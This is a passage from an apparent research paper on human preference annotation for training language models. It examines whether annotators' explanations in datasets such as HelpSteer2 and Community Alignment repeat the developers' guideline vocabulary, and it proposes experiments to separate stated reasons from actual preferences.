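### Reasons in the guideline's words

Even a sincere explanation may repeat the developer's vocabulary. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response on five named qualities before explaining their preference. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify these explanations and found mentions of all five qualities: helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%.

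One justification used by GCAI has separate entries labelled "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", as if the annotator were filling in a form. The model turned it into principles about giving a clear and detailed plan "to enhance helpfulness". A constitution built from such justifications could repeat the developer's own categories while appearing to draw on annotators' reasons.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives annotators even more vocabulary to borrow. Its guidelines include checkboxes for faults such as repetition or missing information, and annotators are asked to write at least 50 words on the helpfulness of each response, as well as a short explanation of their preference. Community Alignment's annotators had no such rubric, so their explanations are a useful comparison. These annotators mention things like the appeal of a bohemian neighbourhood, which is harder to trace to a guideline.

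Annotators who repeat the guidelines' wording may still be giving their own reasons. For example, someone who has always disliked false answers may start citing "correctness" after reading the guidelines. To test whether guidelines change annotators' reasons or only their wording, researchers could randomly assign annotators to three versions of the instructions. One would list "clarity" as a criterion, another would describe it as text that is "easy to follow", and a third would omit it. Everyone would label the same pairs and explain their choices.

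If the first two groups used different words but made similar choices, the wording would have affected only how they described their reasons. The third group is more informative. If its members rarely mentioned clarity but their choices gave it the same weight, the guideline would have affected the stated reasons but not the preferences. If clarity also lost weight in their choices, the guideline would have affected the preferences too. Researchers could also ask half of each group for reasons before any scoring, to see how much the scoring form affects the reasons people give.

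An unusual criterion would make the effect easier to detect. For coding tasks, *HelpSteer3-Preference* told annotators to check whether the code contained enough comments. Some programmers care about this without being told, but a large difference between programmers who were told and those who weren't would be hard to explain except by the instruction.

### What people would stand by

A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts the same person's other choices. The annotator who said that a list made a cycling route easier to follow should also tend to choose lists for cooking or job applications. Community Alignment has annotator identifiers and many explanations, so researchers could compare the reasons people give on some pairs with their individual weights on others. A close match would suggest that the person applies the reason consistently, though they could still have learned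 it from a guideline.

A stricter test would change the feature the annotator mentioned. If she said she chose an answer about renewable energy for its point about public health, researchers could replace that point with padding of equal length and ask her again. If she still chose the same answer, her stated reason probably did not decide her choice. But she might be dismayed to learn this, because she wants informative answers, not padding.

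Her explanation would then be a poor account of her behaviour but reasonable evidence of the standard she endorses. Such standards can be fairly durable, since most PRISM participants who returned after two years still agreed with their general statements about AI. But people can also endorse a standard because it sounds respectable, so agreement alone doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

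A developer deciding what to train a model to do has reason to give more weight to the standard an annotator endorses than to whatever influenced her choice. If the two differ, the developer also has reason to check with her before treating the difference as a mistake.
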